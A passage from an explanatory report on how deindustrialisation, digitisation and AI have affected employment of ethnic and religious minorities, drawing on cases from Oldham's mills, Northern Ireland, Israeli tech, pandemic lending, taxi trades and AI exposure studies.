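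Researchers could compare people with equal savings by linking layoffs to bank or wealth records. They could also study benefit rules that give some displaced workers longer support than others who are otherwise alike. If the extra months raise minority workers' later pay more than other workers' pay, then lack of money was part of what held minority workers back.

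## Histories and surveys of particular communities

Earnings records can show that a displaced worker's pay fell and stayed low, but not which jobs the worker applied for, turned down or never heard about. Interviewers can ask workers about those jobs. For *From Textile Mills to Taxi Ranks*, Kalra interviewed Kashmiri and Pakistani men in Oldham, a cotton-spinning town near Manchester. Most came from Mirpur, a district in the part of Kashmir that Pakistan controls. Kalra interviewed them in the mid-1990s, about a decade after many had lost their mill jobs.

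### Oldham's night shift

In Kalra's account, the mills hired immigrants to run new machinery rather than to keep ageing machinery going. In 1959 the government began paying mill owners to scrap old equipment and buy new, and the new machines were so expensive that they had to run 24 hours a day to pay for themselves. The law had barred women from night work since 1844, and women were 64% of spinning operatives in 1955. White men had better offers from Oldham's aircraft and electrical firms, because cotton wages had fallen by 30% relative to other industries between 1948 and 1965. That left the night shift to South Asian men. A recruit could learn to run a new machine in about six weeks and then teach a cousin.

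The investment that created these jobs also cut others. Mills laid off about 30% of their workers under the 1959 scheme, so the men from Mirpur entered a trade that was already shrinking.

Pakistani workers had their own reasons for going to Oldham, and nearly all had already worked in other towns. In Bradford's woollen mills, a teenage son earned half his father's wage and shifts lasted 12 hours, while in Oldham's cotton mills father and son earned the same and shifts lasted eight hours. Night shifts paid more than day shifts, and a man could work among relatives with few white managers around. The 1966 census counted 710 Pakistani-born people in Oldham, and 30 years later the town's Pakistani population was about 11,500.

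Managers also kept the men on night shifts. When one worker asked for a few weeks of day shifts because his family was ill, the general manager accused him of only wanting to look at the white women. Few could have foreseen that night work would also count against the men when they had to look for other jobs. They worked and lived mostly with each other, so many learned only the English they needed in the mill.

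### How the mills closed

Oldham had 18,234 textile jobs in 1971, 13,324 in 1981, 3,254 in 1991 and 1,827 in 1995. *'You were never out of a job in Oldham'* (Popplewell, 2023) reports that the worst losses came after 1980, a year in which 11 mills closed.

Mill owners blamed cheap imports from Asia. Kalra thinks they exaggerated. Much of the foreign competition in the 1970s came from Europe and the United States, and Kalra follows the geographer Peter Dicken in arguing that rising output per worker destroyed more British textile jobs than foreign goods did. Researchers who measured only import competition could therefore attribute job losses to trade when machines had caused them.

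The job totals cover workers of every background. Kalra argues that South Asian men were hit hardest because they did semi-skilled work in a declining industry, and many were around 50 when it ended. In nearby Rochdale, more than 60% of Pakistani men over 50 were unemployed in 1982. White women could more easily move into the growing number of part-time service jobs. But Popplewell describes one woman who lost her job when her mill closed, found work at another mill and lost that job too, and reports that cuts to child care and health services hurt women in particular.

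Some of the South Asian workers often lost the protection that long service should have given them. The mills allowed only short holidays, so many men left their jobs every two or three years to visit Kashmir, and each time their record of service went back to zero. One had worked at the same mill for 16 years in all when he went to Mirpur for three months in 1981 because of a family emergency. When he returned, the mill had no vacancy for him and he received no redundancy pay. Few British workers of any background received such pay, but the visits home made it even less likely for these men.

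Ideas about who belonged could also override seniority when mills cut jobs. When mills in Rossendale, another Lancashire textile district, planned to dismiss about 300 people, some of the immigrants had served longer than some of the local women. According to the textile union's 1972 account, the Pakistani workers' representatives offered to let their own members go first because the women had roots in the area. The union praised the offer as co-operation. Kalra takes this as a sign that the union saw South Asian members as temporary. A dataset would show only that long-serving immigrants had lost their jobs before newer local staff, which would look like simple discrimination by the employer.

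### A second crowded trade

Some of the older men tried to start businesses in Mirpur, but most of these men came back. Others took worse-paid work in Manchester warehouses, and many never had a regular job again. In the early 1990s more than 30% of Oldham's Pakistani men were unemployed, almost three times the rate for the town as a whole.

Their sons could not retire, and many took up taxi driving or opened takeaways. The change was gradual. One man worked in a mill from six in the morning until two in the afternoon, then drove a taxi from five until midnight. At first, most white-owned taxi firms would not take South Asian drivers. One owner, a local councillor, told an applicant that customers did not want a Black driver. South Asian drivers could join more easily after 1986, when Pakistani drivers began to buy the firms. By 1994, ten of Oldham's 23 private-hire firms had at least one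 South Asian owner.

Taxi work suited men whom other employers rejected. It required a licence and a test of local knowledge, but no qualifications, and a beginner could drive a relative's car while the relative slept. But the trade was just as easy for every other former mill worker to enter, and demand for taxis hardly grew. A driver who had started in 1981 remembered taking £500 in an average week, and far more in the late 1980s. By the time of Kalra's interviews, long before ride-hailing apps reached the trade, another had taken £21 in almost seven hours. A man who helped a cousin get a job in the mill had lost nothing by it, but a cousin who joined him on the taxi rank took some of his fares. "To eat, we have to take off each other's plates," said one driver who worked at the same rank as his father.

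Takeaways were no safer. Kalra followed one from its opening in December 1993 until it closed about a year later. The owner, a former mill worker, had paid £2,000 to take over the business and £500 a month in rent. When it failed, he went back to driving taxis. Many men moved between driving, restaurant work and unemployment, so a survey might have classed the same man as an entrepreneur, an employee or a claimant, depending on the month.

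The former mill workers disagreed about whether they were worse off as drivers. Some missed the regular wage and the company of other workers, and drivers faced violence from passengers. Others liked being their own boss and being free to attend Friday prayers. Pay data alone would not capture either view. The men's memories of the mills may also have grown fonder with time.

Kalra warns against drawing general conclusions from one town. The interviews were mainly with men who had stayed in Oldham, so they may miss those who did better by leaving. But Prospect, a British magazine, described the same main sequence in Burnley and Bradford, where men from Mirpur with little English found few service jobs outside taxis and restaurants. It also called the early mill years a golden age of integration, in which the newcomers worked alongside white people. Kalra's interviews suggest less integration,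 at least on the night shift, where the only white person a man regularly dealt with might be the foreman.

### Black women at the switchboard

Women have also been hired into occupations that technology was about to shrink. The historian Venus Green describes a case in *Race on the Line* (2001), a history of the Bell System, the companies that ran most American telephones.

For decades the telephone companies kept Black women off their switchboards and promoted the operator as a polite white lady. They hired a few Black operators in the 1940s and large numbers only in the 1960s. By then callers were dialling more of their own long-distance calls, and computerised equipment was taking over much of the remaining work. The companies therefore needed fewer operators and could control more closely how fast they worked.

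According to Green, the timing followed from the companies' need for cheap replacements as white women in the big cities left for better jobs and the companies gradually automated the work. The Oldham mills had hired South Asian men in similar circumstances. These cases make it plausible that employers open a job to an excluded group partly because the job is losing its value, although civil-rights pressure was also pushing American employers to hire Black workers in the 1960s. Two histories can't establish how often employers do this, but the long occupational record described earlier, in which Black workers caught up in routine-manual jobs just as those jobs began to disappear, suggests that the timing itself is not rare.

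### British Muslims and the unexplained gap

The men in Oldham were Muslim, South Asian, mostly born abroad and often without qualifications. Their stories can't show which of these facts employers held against them. A large survey can help by comparing Muslims with people who are similar in most other respects.

*British Muslims are Still Being Discriminated Against at Work*, by Mustafa, cites a parliamentary committee's 2016 report that 12.8% of Muslims were unemployed, compared with 5.4% of the whole population. Part of this difference reflects age, schooling and place of birth. Researchers use statistical models to remove the effect of such differences, and call what remains the "Muslim penalty". For example, if the unemployment gap is 7 percentage points overall but 4 between people of the same age, education and birthplace, the penalty is 4 points. The penalty includes the effects of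 everything the survey didn't measure, such as a lack of useful contacts or an employer's prejudice, so it is not a measure of discrimination alone.

Cultural differences did not convincingly explain why Muslims in Britain work less, according to research by Sweida-Metwally of the University of Bristol, reported by Daily Sabah. A long-standing view attributes this employment penalty to traditional beliefs about women's roles, poor English or friendships confined to their own ethnic group. Sweida-Metwally tested that view with *Understanding Society*, a survey that interviews the same British households every year. If the view were correct, the penalty should shrink once the model accounts for these factors.

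White British Muslims did not appear to suffer a penalty, while Arab Muslims did. Arab men with no religion were also among those most likely to be out of work, and employers may assume from their names or appearance that they are Muslim. Black African and Black Caribbean men had a high risk of unemployment whatever their religion, according to the University of Bristol's *Poor labour market performance amongst Muslims in Britain is not due to cultural habits*. Sweida-Metwally concludes that British employers penalise both religion and colour, and perhaps country of origin.

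The pattern is consistent with discrimination, but it could have other causes. White British Muslims include converts who grew up with British schooling and family contacts, while an Arab man without a religion may be a recent refugee whose degree British employers don't recognise. Sweida-Metwally therefore also relies on field experiments, and in comments quoted by The National (2022) he calls their evidence of anti-Muslim discrimination "overwhelming". Those experiments can show that some employers prefer one application to another, but not how much of the national gap results from such choices.

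The effects of family roles and discrimination are hardest to separate for women. Colour and religion both help predict which men are out of work, but for women religion is a much better predictor than colour of both unemployment and inactivity (neither having a job nor looking for one). A woman may be inactive because she prefers to raise her children at home, can't afford child care or gave up after many rejections, and a survey can easily put all three in the same category. Her stated beliefs about women's roles may not show which reason applies, since they may have changed after she stopped looking for work.

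Unemployment is a better test because it counts only people who want a job. In the 2011 census, Muslim women did worse than women from other religious minorities, and their disadvantage was greater in unemployment than in the level of job they held when employed. The main obstacle therefore seems to be getting hired. If so, a Muslim woman who loses a clerical job to software could face a longer search than an equally qualified colleague.

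### Northern Ireland: a gap that mostly closed

In 1971, 17.3% of Catholic men in Northern Ireland were unemployed, compared with 6.6% of Protestant men. Shipbuilding and engineering employed mainly Protestants, and jobs were most plentiful around Belfast, where Protestants were most concentrated. Heavy industry then declined, while Parliament passed increasingly strict laws on fair employment. *The Evolution of Catholic-Protestant Labour Market Inequality in Northern Ireland, 1983-2014* (Rowland, McVicar and Shuttleworth, 2018) uses large census samples to measure how the gap changed. In the table, "similar men" are men of the same age, education, health, family situation, type of housing and area.

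| | Catholic unemployment | Protestant unemployment | Gap (points) | Gap between similar men (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 29.8% | 13.5% | 16.3 | 10.9 |
| 2001 | 10.4% | 5.8% | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 2011 | 12.2% | 7.4% | 4.8 | 3.2 |

Among similar women, the gap fell from 4.4 points in 1991 to 0.8 in 2011.

The improvement for men looks smaller in relative terms. A Catholic man was 2.2 times as likely as a Protestant man to be unemployed in 1991, and still about 1.65 times as likely in 2011. If Protestant unemployment had fallen as it did but the ratio had stayed at 2.2, the gap in 2011 would have been about 9 points. So roughly 7 of the 11.5 points by which the gap narrowed came with the general fall in unemployment, and about 4 came from the fall in the ratio.

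Rowland and colleagues conclude that deindustrialisation played a gradual and limited part in narrowing the unemployment gap between Catholics and Protestants. Protestant unemployment also fell, by almost half, so the gap did not narrow because Protestants lost their privileged jobs and fell to the Catholics' level. The industries that had most favoured Protestant men had largely collapsed by the late 1980s, before most of the narrowing took place. A construction boom from 1996 probably helped Catholic men, who were more likely to be builders, but it came too late to explain the earlier improvement.

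Job growth matters more in their account. Northern Ireland gained about 149,400 employee jobs between 1987 and 2001, an increase of 29.6%. Even if employers had shared these jobs equally, Catholics stood to gain most because more of them were unemployed.

Better schooling helped in a similar way. Among men with no qualifications in 1991, Catholics were 13.8 percentage points more likely to be unemployed than similar Protestants. Among the most educated, the difference was 1.4 points. Both communities then became much better educated. If the gap at each level of education had stayed as it was in 1991, the rise in education alone would have reduced the overall gap between similar men from 10.9 points to 6.8. This did not require Catholics to overtake Protestants in education, because men from both communities were moving into the part of the labour market where religion mattered least.

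The law's contribution is harder to measure. A 1976 act banned religious discrimination in employment, but several years later Catholic men were still more than twice as likely to be unemployed. A stronger act in 1989 made employers record the religious composition of their workforce, review their hiring and take remedial steps if one community was under-represented. Some employers then made agreements to recruit more of the under-represented group, and research cited by Rowland and colleagues found that the religious balance improved more at these employers than at others between 1990 and 2005. This is good evidence that the agreements changed who worked where, but it doesn't show that they lowered Catholic unemployment, because a firm can recruit Catholics who already have jobs.

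The annual surveys are too erratic to date the law's effect. The gap between similar people fell from 11.0 points in 1987 to 6.2 in 1990, mostly too early for the 1989 act to be responsible. It rose to 7.8 points in 1991, fell to 2.4 by 1994 and rose again to 5.5 in 1997, before settling below 2 points from 2000. Some of these swings probably come from small samples. The paramilitary ceasefires and the 1998 Good Friday Agreement, which set up power-sharing between the communities, came in the same decade as the jobs boom and the new hiring rules. Because all of these happened together in one place, their separate effects cannot be observed.

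Some Catholic men may also have stopped looking for work, which would have removed them from the unemployment figures. The gap in inactivity between similar Catholic and Protestant men rose from 0.7 percentage points in 1991 to 2.2 in 2001. This increase is too small to account for most of the change.

Monitoring has continued, and in 2022 Catholics made up 50.1% of the monitored workforce, outnumbering Protestants for the first time, according to The Irish Times' *Catholics outnumber Protestants in Northern Ireland workforce for the first time* (2024). That percentage excludes people whose community the employer could not determine, who were about 9% of the monitored workforce in 2017. Monitoring covers about two-thirds of people in work, according to the Equality Commission for Northern Ireland's *Fair employment monitoring report 34*. It omits the self-employed, school teachers and private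 firms with ten or fewer staff, according to Legal-Island's *28th Annual Fair Employment Monitoring Report Published* (2019). The same system in Oldham would have counted Pakistani men while they worked in the mills, but not after they became self-employed taxi drivers.

### Israel: an alternative to India

The threat of offshoring created jobs for ultra-Orthodox Jewish women. Because so many ultra-Orthodox men are full-time religious students, their wives often have to earn the family's living. In the 2000s Matrix, Israel's largest information technology company, opened a software centre for these women in Modi'in Illit, an ultra-Orthodox settlement in the occupied West Bank. Algazi's *Offshore Zionism* reports that the company advertised it as "the first Zionist local offshore outsourcing". Clients could have programming and testing done cheaply without the distance, language problems and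 time difference of sending it to Asia.

Low pay was part of the attraction of hiring ultra-Orthodox women in Israel. The Jerusalem Post's *Haredi women may be solution to outsourcing jobs* quotes an industry leader who feared that the country would lose 20,000 to 30,000 technology jobs to countries such as India and China. The women, he said, "work at a very low wage". Libi Affen, who ran the centre, objected that their labour was not inherently cheap and that a company hiring them individually should not expect to pay less.

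If Affen is right, the low wage had more to do with the arrangement than with the workers. The centre offered a job close to home with a manager who shared the women's way of life, and few other technology employers did. When it advertised its first 28 positions, 800 women applied, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *How high tech went Charedi*. With that many applicants, it had little need to raise pay. Algazi's broader criticism is that the company was using low-paid women in settlements that the state subsidised, so the public was helping to keep its labour costs down. The women may still have been choosing between this job and a worse one.

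The centre and a sister office later employed more than 350 religious women, a success for one company but a tiny number compared with the jobs the industry feared losing. CTech's *Only 4% of Employed Haredi Women in Israel Work in Tech* cites a 2017 report that found only about 1,100 ultra-Orthodox women working as software developers in Israel, less than 1% of those with jobs. That is well below the 4% in the title, which implies that most ultra-Orthodox women in the industry did other work. More recently, ultra-Orthodox women were 1.9% of all high-tech employees and about 5.5% of the women among them, roughly half their share of the population, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *Ultra-Orthodox and Arab Women Comprise Less Than 2.5% of High-Tech Employees*. Arab women, for whom no comparable scheme became well known, were 0.6% of employees.

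The numbers have stayed low partly because most of the women train at religious seminaries and then earn a vocational certificate, which employers value less than a degree. According to Ynet's *Beyond teaching and daycare*, rabbis would not approve degree courses, so KamaTech, an organisation that helps ultra-Orthodox people into the industry, added about 700 hours of study to the certificate.

A company can send work to Modi'in Illit or Bangalore if it can specify the task in writing and check the result from a distance. Software testing and simple programming meet both conditions, which also make them suitable for a language model. The women who do this work may therefore be more exposed to AI than the average Israeli programmer. They could also find it harder to recover from a layoff, because a certificate that one local employer accepts may count for little elsewhere, and a mother who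 needs to work near home has few employers to choose from.

That is an inference from the kind of work they do, and it applies to a small part of the community. Far more ultra-Orthodox women work outside technology, many in teaching and child care, where the tasks are very different. The average risk for all ultra-Orthodox women could therefore be low even if the few who had moved into the best-known new occupation faced the greatest risk.

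## Digital platforms, automated lending and online services

When the US government offered emergency loans to small businesses in 2020, Black owners fared much better with lenders that used software to process applications than with banks that relied on staff. Other digital systems have made minorities pay more or wait longer, and some now threaten trades that employ many of them.

### Emergency loans without a loan officer

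The Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) lent American firms $799 billion during the pandemic. A firm could borrow two and a half times its monthly payroll, and the loan became a grant if the firm spent it on wages and a few other costs. Employees could therefore lose their jobs if a lender refused their firm a loan. The government guaranteed every loan and set the terms, but private lenders decided which firms to serve first. Some lenders received at least 100 times their usual number of applications. The first $349 billion ran out in 13 days, and owners still in the queue had to wait for Congress to approve more.

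In ordinary lending it is hard to tell prejudice from caution about risk. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* by studying loans from the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP). PPP lenders lost nothing if a borrower defaulted, so they had no financial reason to judge applicants by the average risk of their group. Howell and colleagues predicted each owner's race from name and location, roughly the information a loan officer would have had. The results were similar for owners who had stated their race.

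In the Paycheck Protection Program, Black-owned firms received 3.3% of small banks' loans, 6.2% of the four largest banks' loans and 26.5% of loans from fintech lenders, which are online firms with highly automated systems. Fintechs made 17.4% of all the program's loans but more than half of those to Black-owned firms.

Much of this difference could arise without prejudice. Black-owned firms were 40 percentage points more likely than other firms to borrow from a fintech, but only 12.1 points more likely once Howell and colleagues accounted for loan size, location, industry and type of business. Lenders earned a 5% fee on loans up to $350,000, so a $15,000 loan brought in $750 and a $300,000 loan $15,000. A bank whose staff checked every payroll by hand had good reason to start with the large loans. Software made small loans worth processing, and online lenders didn't need a branch near the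 customer.

Howell and colleagues tested whether human discretion also mattered by looking at smaller banks that handed their processing to a software company partway through the programme. Before automating, these banks made 4.4% of their loans to Black-owned firms. Automation raised that share by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks that did not automate, and the rise was still 4.3 points among comparable firms and loans.

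A second test used about 280,000 completed applications from Lendio, an online marketplace that sent them to banks and fintechs almost at random. Fintechs were as likely to lend to Black-owned firms as to others. At conventional lenders, Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points, or about 12%, less likely to get a loan. They were also 5.8 points more likely to end up with no PPP loan from any lender, so applying elsewhere did not make up for the first refusal.

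Automation helped Black-owned firms most in places with more anti-Black prejudice, which Howell and colleagues assessed using measures including racist Google searches, tests of bias and housing segregation. Banks favoured their existing customers, but neither this nor fraud nor the firms' revenues explained the racial gap. The most likely explanation for the remaining gap is that bank employees put Black owners further back in the queue or turned them down, and that software left fewer such decisions to employees.

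This is strong evidence, though two of the researchers had ties to Ocrolus, a company that processes financial documents for lenders and supplied some of the data. Automation did not close the gap everywhere. Howell and colleagues cite a study of restaurants in which minority owners were still less likely to get a PPP loan, because fintechs only partly offset the gap in bank lending. The software's task was also unusually easy, because it had to check payrolls and identities but not predict who would repay.

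### Mortgages priced by algorithm

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy many American mortgages, take on the risk of default and charge lenders a set price for it. If two borrowers fall into the same risk category, the lender therefore has no extra risk to justify charging one of them more.

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) found in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* that Black and Latino borrowers paid 7.9 basis points more than comparable borrowers on loans to buy a home and 3.6 more on refinancing. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so the larger figure comes to about $200 in the first year of a $250,000 loan. Fintech lenders also overcharged minorities, but by about 40% less, and did not discriminate in deciding whom to accept.

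The version that Bartlett and colleagues published in 2022 is less encouraging. The interest-rate gap on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was about the same at fintechs as at other lenders, and it was smaller at fintechs only for some mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration. Other researchers argue that part of the apparent gap on these insured loans reflects the up-front fees that some borrowers pay to get a lower rate.

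Software can overcharge minority borrowers without any information about race. A lender that replaces loan officers with software still has an incentive to charge each customer as much as they will accept. If the software sets higher prices for people who are unlikely to compare offers, and those people live disproportionately in Black or Latino neighbourhoods, minority borrowers will pay more.

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, examines government underwriting software that does not consider race. The software is still less likely to approve minority applicants, who tend to have lower credit scores and more debt. These and other observable risk factors explain most of the racial gap in lenders' refusals. The unexplained gap is 1 to 2 percentage points, and lenders probably had legitimate reasons for at least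 some of it.

Credit scores can also carry the harm from one technology transition into the next. A worker who misses payments after a factory closes will look like a worse risk to any lender, human or automated. If one group spends longer out of work after layoffs, as Black men did in several of the studies of displaced workers, a race-blind system will turn down more of that group's applicants.

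### When the driver can see a name

Ride-hailing apps replaced hailing a taxi on the street, but most still let drivers refuse passengers. In *Racial and Gender Discrimination in Transportation Network Companies*, Ge, Knittel and colleagues (2016) tested how drivers in Boston used that freedom. Their assistants took nearly 1,000 rides on fixed routes, switching at random between accounts with African American-sounding and white-sounding names.

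Ge and colleagues found that Uber drivers, who saw a passenger's name only after accepting a trip, were twice as likely to cancel if the name sounded African American. For men with such names in sparsely populated areas, cancellation was more than three times as likely. Lyft passengers were picked up at the same rate whatever their name. But Lyft drivers saw a name and photograph with the request, KQED (2016) reported, so they could ignore a passenger without leaving a cancellation on record. The equal pick-up rate is therefore weak evidence that Lyft drivers discriminated less.

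Discrimination was probably worse with street taxis than with ride-hailing apps. In Seattle, the first taxi stopped for white testers nearly 60% of the time and for Black testers less than 20% of the time, according to Business Insider's *Uber drivers are more likely to cancel on men with 'black-sounding' names*. Black testers saw six or seven taxis pass in a fifth of cases, while no white tester saw more than four pass. These figures can't show how much the apps helped, because a taxi passing someone isn't equivalent to a driver cancelling a booking. Wirtschafter (2019), in *Driver discrimination still a problem*, also concludes that the apps narrowed the gap without closing it.

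Hiding passengers' names would remove one cue, but Ge and colleagues warn that it could lead to unequal treatment in other ways. A driver can still judge a passenger by the pick-up address. Unequal treatment has the largest consequences for people without cars. In England they take about five times as many taxi and minicab trips as people with cars, and 15% of all taxi and minicab trips are to or from work, according to the Department for Transport's *Taxi and private hire vehicle statistics, England, 2024 (revised)* (2024).

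### Claiming benefits online

Digitisation can also remove someone who helped people use a service. Most claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, apply through a website and then use an online journal to record their job search and message an adviser. In a survey the Department for Work and Pensions published in 2018, only 54% of claimants had managed to register their claim online without help.

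That figure covers claimants of every background. But in the 2021 census of England and Wales, just over a million people said they could not speak English well or at all. Someone who speaks as little English as many of Oldham's mill workers did might take longer to complete the form and wait longer for the first payment. A claimant who misunderstands a message can miss an appointment and lose money. Either problem makes it harder to wait for a decent job, so losing a job does more harm even if the benefit rules are the same for everyone.

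Other minority claimants may gain from claiming online, because they avoid clerks who might react badly to an accent or a headscarf and can translate pages at their own pace. It is unclear whether the gains or the losses are larger, because neither the survey nor the census compares outcomes for claimants from different groups. The department moved areas onto the full online system on different dates, so researchers with ethnicity data could compare claims and payments before and after each move.

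### London's two taxi trades

Berger, Chen and Frey (2018) estimated in *Drivers of Disruption?* that Uber's arrival in an American city lowered established taxi drivers' earnings by about 10%. In New York, more than nine in ten yellow-cab drivers were immigrants. A medallion, the permit each cab needs, sold for over $1 million in 2014 and for less than $200,000 by 2018. Reckless lending had helped inflate the earlier price, so ride-hailing apps don't account for the whole fall. Most of the city's app drivers were immigrants too, so the same communities included people who lost their savings and people who found work.

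In London, the black-cab trade shrank, and most of its drivers were white British. Black-cab drivers can pick up passengers in the street, but must first pass a hard test of their knowledge of the city's roads. Private-hire drivers, including Uber's, can take only advance bookings. Transport for London (TfL) licenses both. The table combines yearly totals from TfL's *Licensing information* with ethnicity figures that TfL extracted in February 2017.

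| | Black-cab drivers | Private-hire drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed in 2013/14 | 25,538 | 65,656 |
| Licensed in 2024/25 | 16,676 | 106,468 |
| White British, 2017 | 82% | 9% |
| Asian, 2017 | 4% | 49% |
| Black, 2017 | 6% | 21% |

The percentages exclude the 18% of black-cab drivers and 32% of private-hire drivers who declined to give their ethnicity. Only 31% of private-hire drivers answered the question on religion, and 59% of those who did were Muslim.

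Satellite navigation and booking apps let newcomers compete with drivers who had spent years memorising streets. As in Dicandia's model, the technology made ability matter less. But competition from the apps only partly explains the decline in black-cab drivers. By January 2026, 6.4% of them were aged 40 or under, according to the trade publication TaxiPoint, so many of the losses probably came from older drivers retiring with few young ones to replace them.

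More licences don't necessarily mean more income, because an app can crowd a whole city's trade as former mill workers crowded Oldham's taxi ranks.

National figures also suggest a less impressive gain than the London table does. The Department for Transport reports that the Asian share of drivers in England rose from 29% in 2010 to 42.1% in 2024, while the white share fell from 63% to 41.5%. The number of people who gave driving as their occupation fell from between 160,000 and 214,000 in the 2010s to about 133,000 in 2024. These figures imply about 56,000 Asian drivers in 2024, compared with between 46,000 and 62,000 in 2010. The Asian share therefore rose mainly because white drivers left. However, the number of licences grew, so the survey may miss people who drive as a second job.

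### Taxis without drivers

Driverless taxis threaten jobs in a trade that minorities entered. The headline of a 2026 Irish Times article, *Robotaxis are coming for important jobs and immigrants will bear the brunt*, predicts that immigrants will be hit hardest. London's licensing data make this plausible, but they are nine years old and record ethnicity rather than birthplace, so they don't show how many drivers are immigrants.

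London so far has too few of these vehicles to have displaced many people. In August 2026 TfL approved a one-year trial of up to 15 supervised cars from Uber and the British company Wayve, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). Eastern Eye's *Uber Robotaxis Cost the Same as Normal London Rides* (2026) reports that the cars charge normal fares and still carry a safety driver. A company needs a government permit to run a service with nobody at the wheel, and in London the permit also requires TfL's consent. Several companies hoped to start by the end of 2026, according to the London Assembly's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). Private-hire drivers told the Assembly's transport committee that they were desperately worried about their livelihoods, and the committee urged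 TfL to seek funding for a fair transition.

The world's commercial robotaxi fleet more than doubled in 2025 to about 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency figures quoted in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026). That is less than a tenth of the number of private-hire vehicles in London. But drivers can lose income well before they lose their work, because robotaxis compete for the same fares. A union of Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta says this is already happening, according to *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026). The union has an interest in making that case, and its claim doesn't show which ethnic groups are losing most.

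If London's drivers do lose their trade, layoff figures will miss most of the losses because about 89% of drivers in England are self-employed. They would get no redundancy pay, and would first lose income through longer waits between fares. Their average age is 48. Many men had turned to taxi work after losing factory jobs. Robotaxi companies need people to support and maintain their fleets, but former drivers would have to persuade an employer to hire them, which many had avoided by working for themselves.

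Digitisation tends to narrow the gap between minorities and the majority when it stops people from putting minority applicants or customers last, as it did in the pandemic loan programme, and to widen it when it automates a trade that a minority relies on. Driverless taxis could have both effects. A Black passenger in Boston could gain because there would be no driver to cancel the trip, while a Bangladeshi driver in London could lose his living.

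## AI: projections and early employment data by group

In London, 53% of Asian workers, 47% of white workers and 34% of Black workers have jobs exposed to generative AI, according to *London's workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence* (Dwan-O'Reilly, 2026), a study for the city's government. In the United States, the consulting firm McKinsey expects automation of all kinds to remove a larger share of Black and Latino people's work than of white and Asian people's. The two rankings would probably conflict even if they covered the same country, because an exposure score measures what software could do, while McKinsey's forecast estimates how much work employers will stop paying people for.

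### From tasks to a score

Dwan-O'Reilly adapted scores that the International Labour Organization (ILO) published in 2025. The ILO's researchers started with about 30,000 tasks from occupations in the international classification of jobs. Workers judged how far generative AI could automate some of these tasks in a real workplace, and experts reviewed their answers. Two language models then scored the remaining tasks, using the reviewed answers as a guide.

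The ILO gives each occupation an average score across its tasks and a measure of how much those scores vary. Suppose two jobs have four tasks each, scored from 0 to 1. The tasks in the first job score 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, and those in the second score 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. Both jobs average 0.65, but the standard deviation is 0.05 in the first and 0.26 in the second. The ILO would treat the first job as easier to automate, because software could do much of every task in it. In the second job, an employer still needs somebody for the task that scored 0.3, and that person may use AI for the rest.

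The ILO sorts occupations into four levels of exposure and a remainder with little exposure. Bookkeepers and most clerks are at Level 4, where nearly every task scores high. Economists and software developers are at Level 3, management consultants at Level 2 and sales assistants at Level 1. Carpenters, care workers and primary school teachers have little exposure. A group's exposure is the share of its workers in occupations at any of the four levels.

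This method gives every task in an occupation the same weight, whether the task takes five minutes a week or most of the day. It also gives everyone in an occupation the same score. If an employer's Black accountants are mostly juniors who prepare routine accounts, and its white accountants mostly advise clients, the score won't reflect the difference between them.

*AI & Jobs*, a report by the campaign group TechEquity, sorts 28 widely cited studies by their conclusions. Thirteen found that AI is causing or will cause significant job losses, 13 found the outcome unclear, and two projected that new jobs would make up for any losses. TechEquity objects that more than half of the 13 pessimistic studies used an AI model to judge what AI can do. It also objects that exposure studies treat a job as a list of separate tasks and assume that an employer will replace a worker whenever software can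 do the work. The objection about AI judges applies only partly to the ILO, which built its scores on workers' own judgements, and the ILO does not assume replacement.

The scores describe AI as it was in early 2025. AI systems have since become much better at doing long tasks on their own, so the estimated share of exposed jobs is probably now too low. Dwan-O'Reilly expects such advances to change the scale and speed of the effects more than the ranking of occupations.

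### London's exposed workers

About 46% of London's workers, or 2.4 million people, are in exposed occupations, compared with 38% in the UK as a whole. Asian workers' exposure is 7 percentage points above the London average. Nearly all of that gap is at Level 3, where AI seems more likely to change jobs than to remove them. About 20% of Asian workers are in Level 3 jobs, compared with 14% of all workers. At Level 4, the shares are about 7% and 6%.

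The 313,000 Londoners at Level 4 are mostly administrative staff, whose pay tends to fall between the 10th and 30th percentiles. Women hold almost 60% of these jobs. Levels 2 and 3 include many professionals paid between the 70th and 90th percentiles, who are more likely to have degrees and skills that other employers want.

Dwan-O'Reilly links the differences in exposure between ethnic groups to unequal access to education and well-paid professional work. Black workers' low exposure is not good news in itself, because a group that employers kept out of office jobs will have little exposure to software that does office work.

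"Asian" is also a broad category. Dwan-O'Reilly notes that only some Asian groups are concentrated in professional and computing jobs. Many of London's private-hire drivers are also Asian, and generative AI can do little of their work. The 53% may therefore combine programmers, who are heavily exposed to generative AI, with drivers, who are threatened mainly by driverless taxis.

Dwan-O'Reilly's breakdown by personal characteristics covers age, sex and ethnicity but not religion. Researchers could fill part of the gap by applying the same exposure scores to census data on religion and occupation. Hindus and Jews would probably score as highly exposed, because so many of them work in professional occupations. As with Asian Londoners, high exposure would be only weak evidence of how many would lose their jobs.

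### What changes when robots count

The McKinsey Institute for Economic Mobility published *Advancing US economic mobility in the age of AI* in November 2026. Its researchers divided about 900 occupations into work activities and projected how demand for labour would change between 2025 and 2035, according to EconoTimes' *McKinsey says AI may widen US mobility gaps by race* (2026). They combined these projections with official data on who does which job.

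McKinsey expects automation to take over about the same share of each racial group's working hours, but to displace more of those hours for Black and Latino workers. It counts an automated hour as displaced if the employer then needs less labour, and as augmented if not. It expects displacement of 40% of automated hours for Black workers, 41% for Latino workers, 37% for white workers and 36% for Asian workers.

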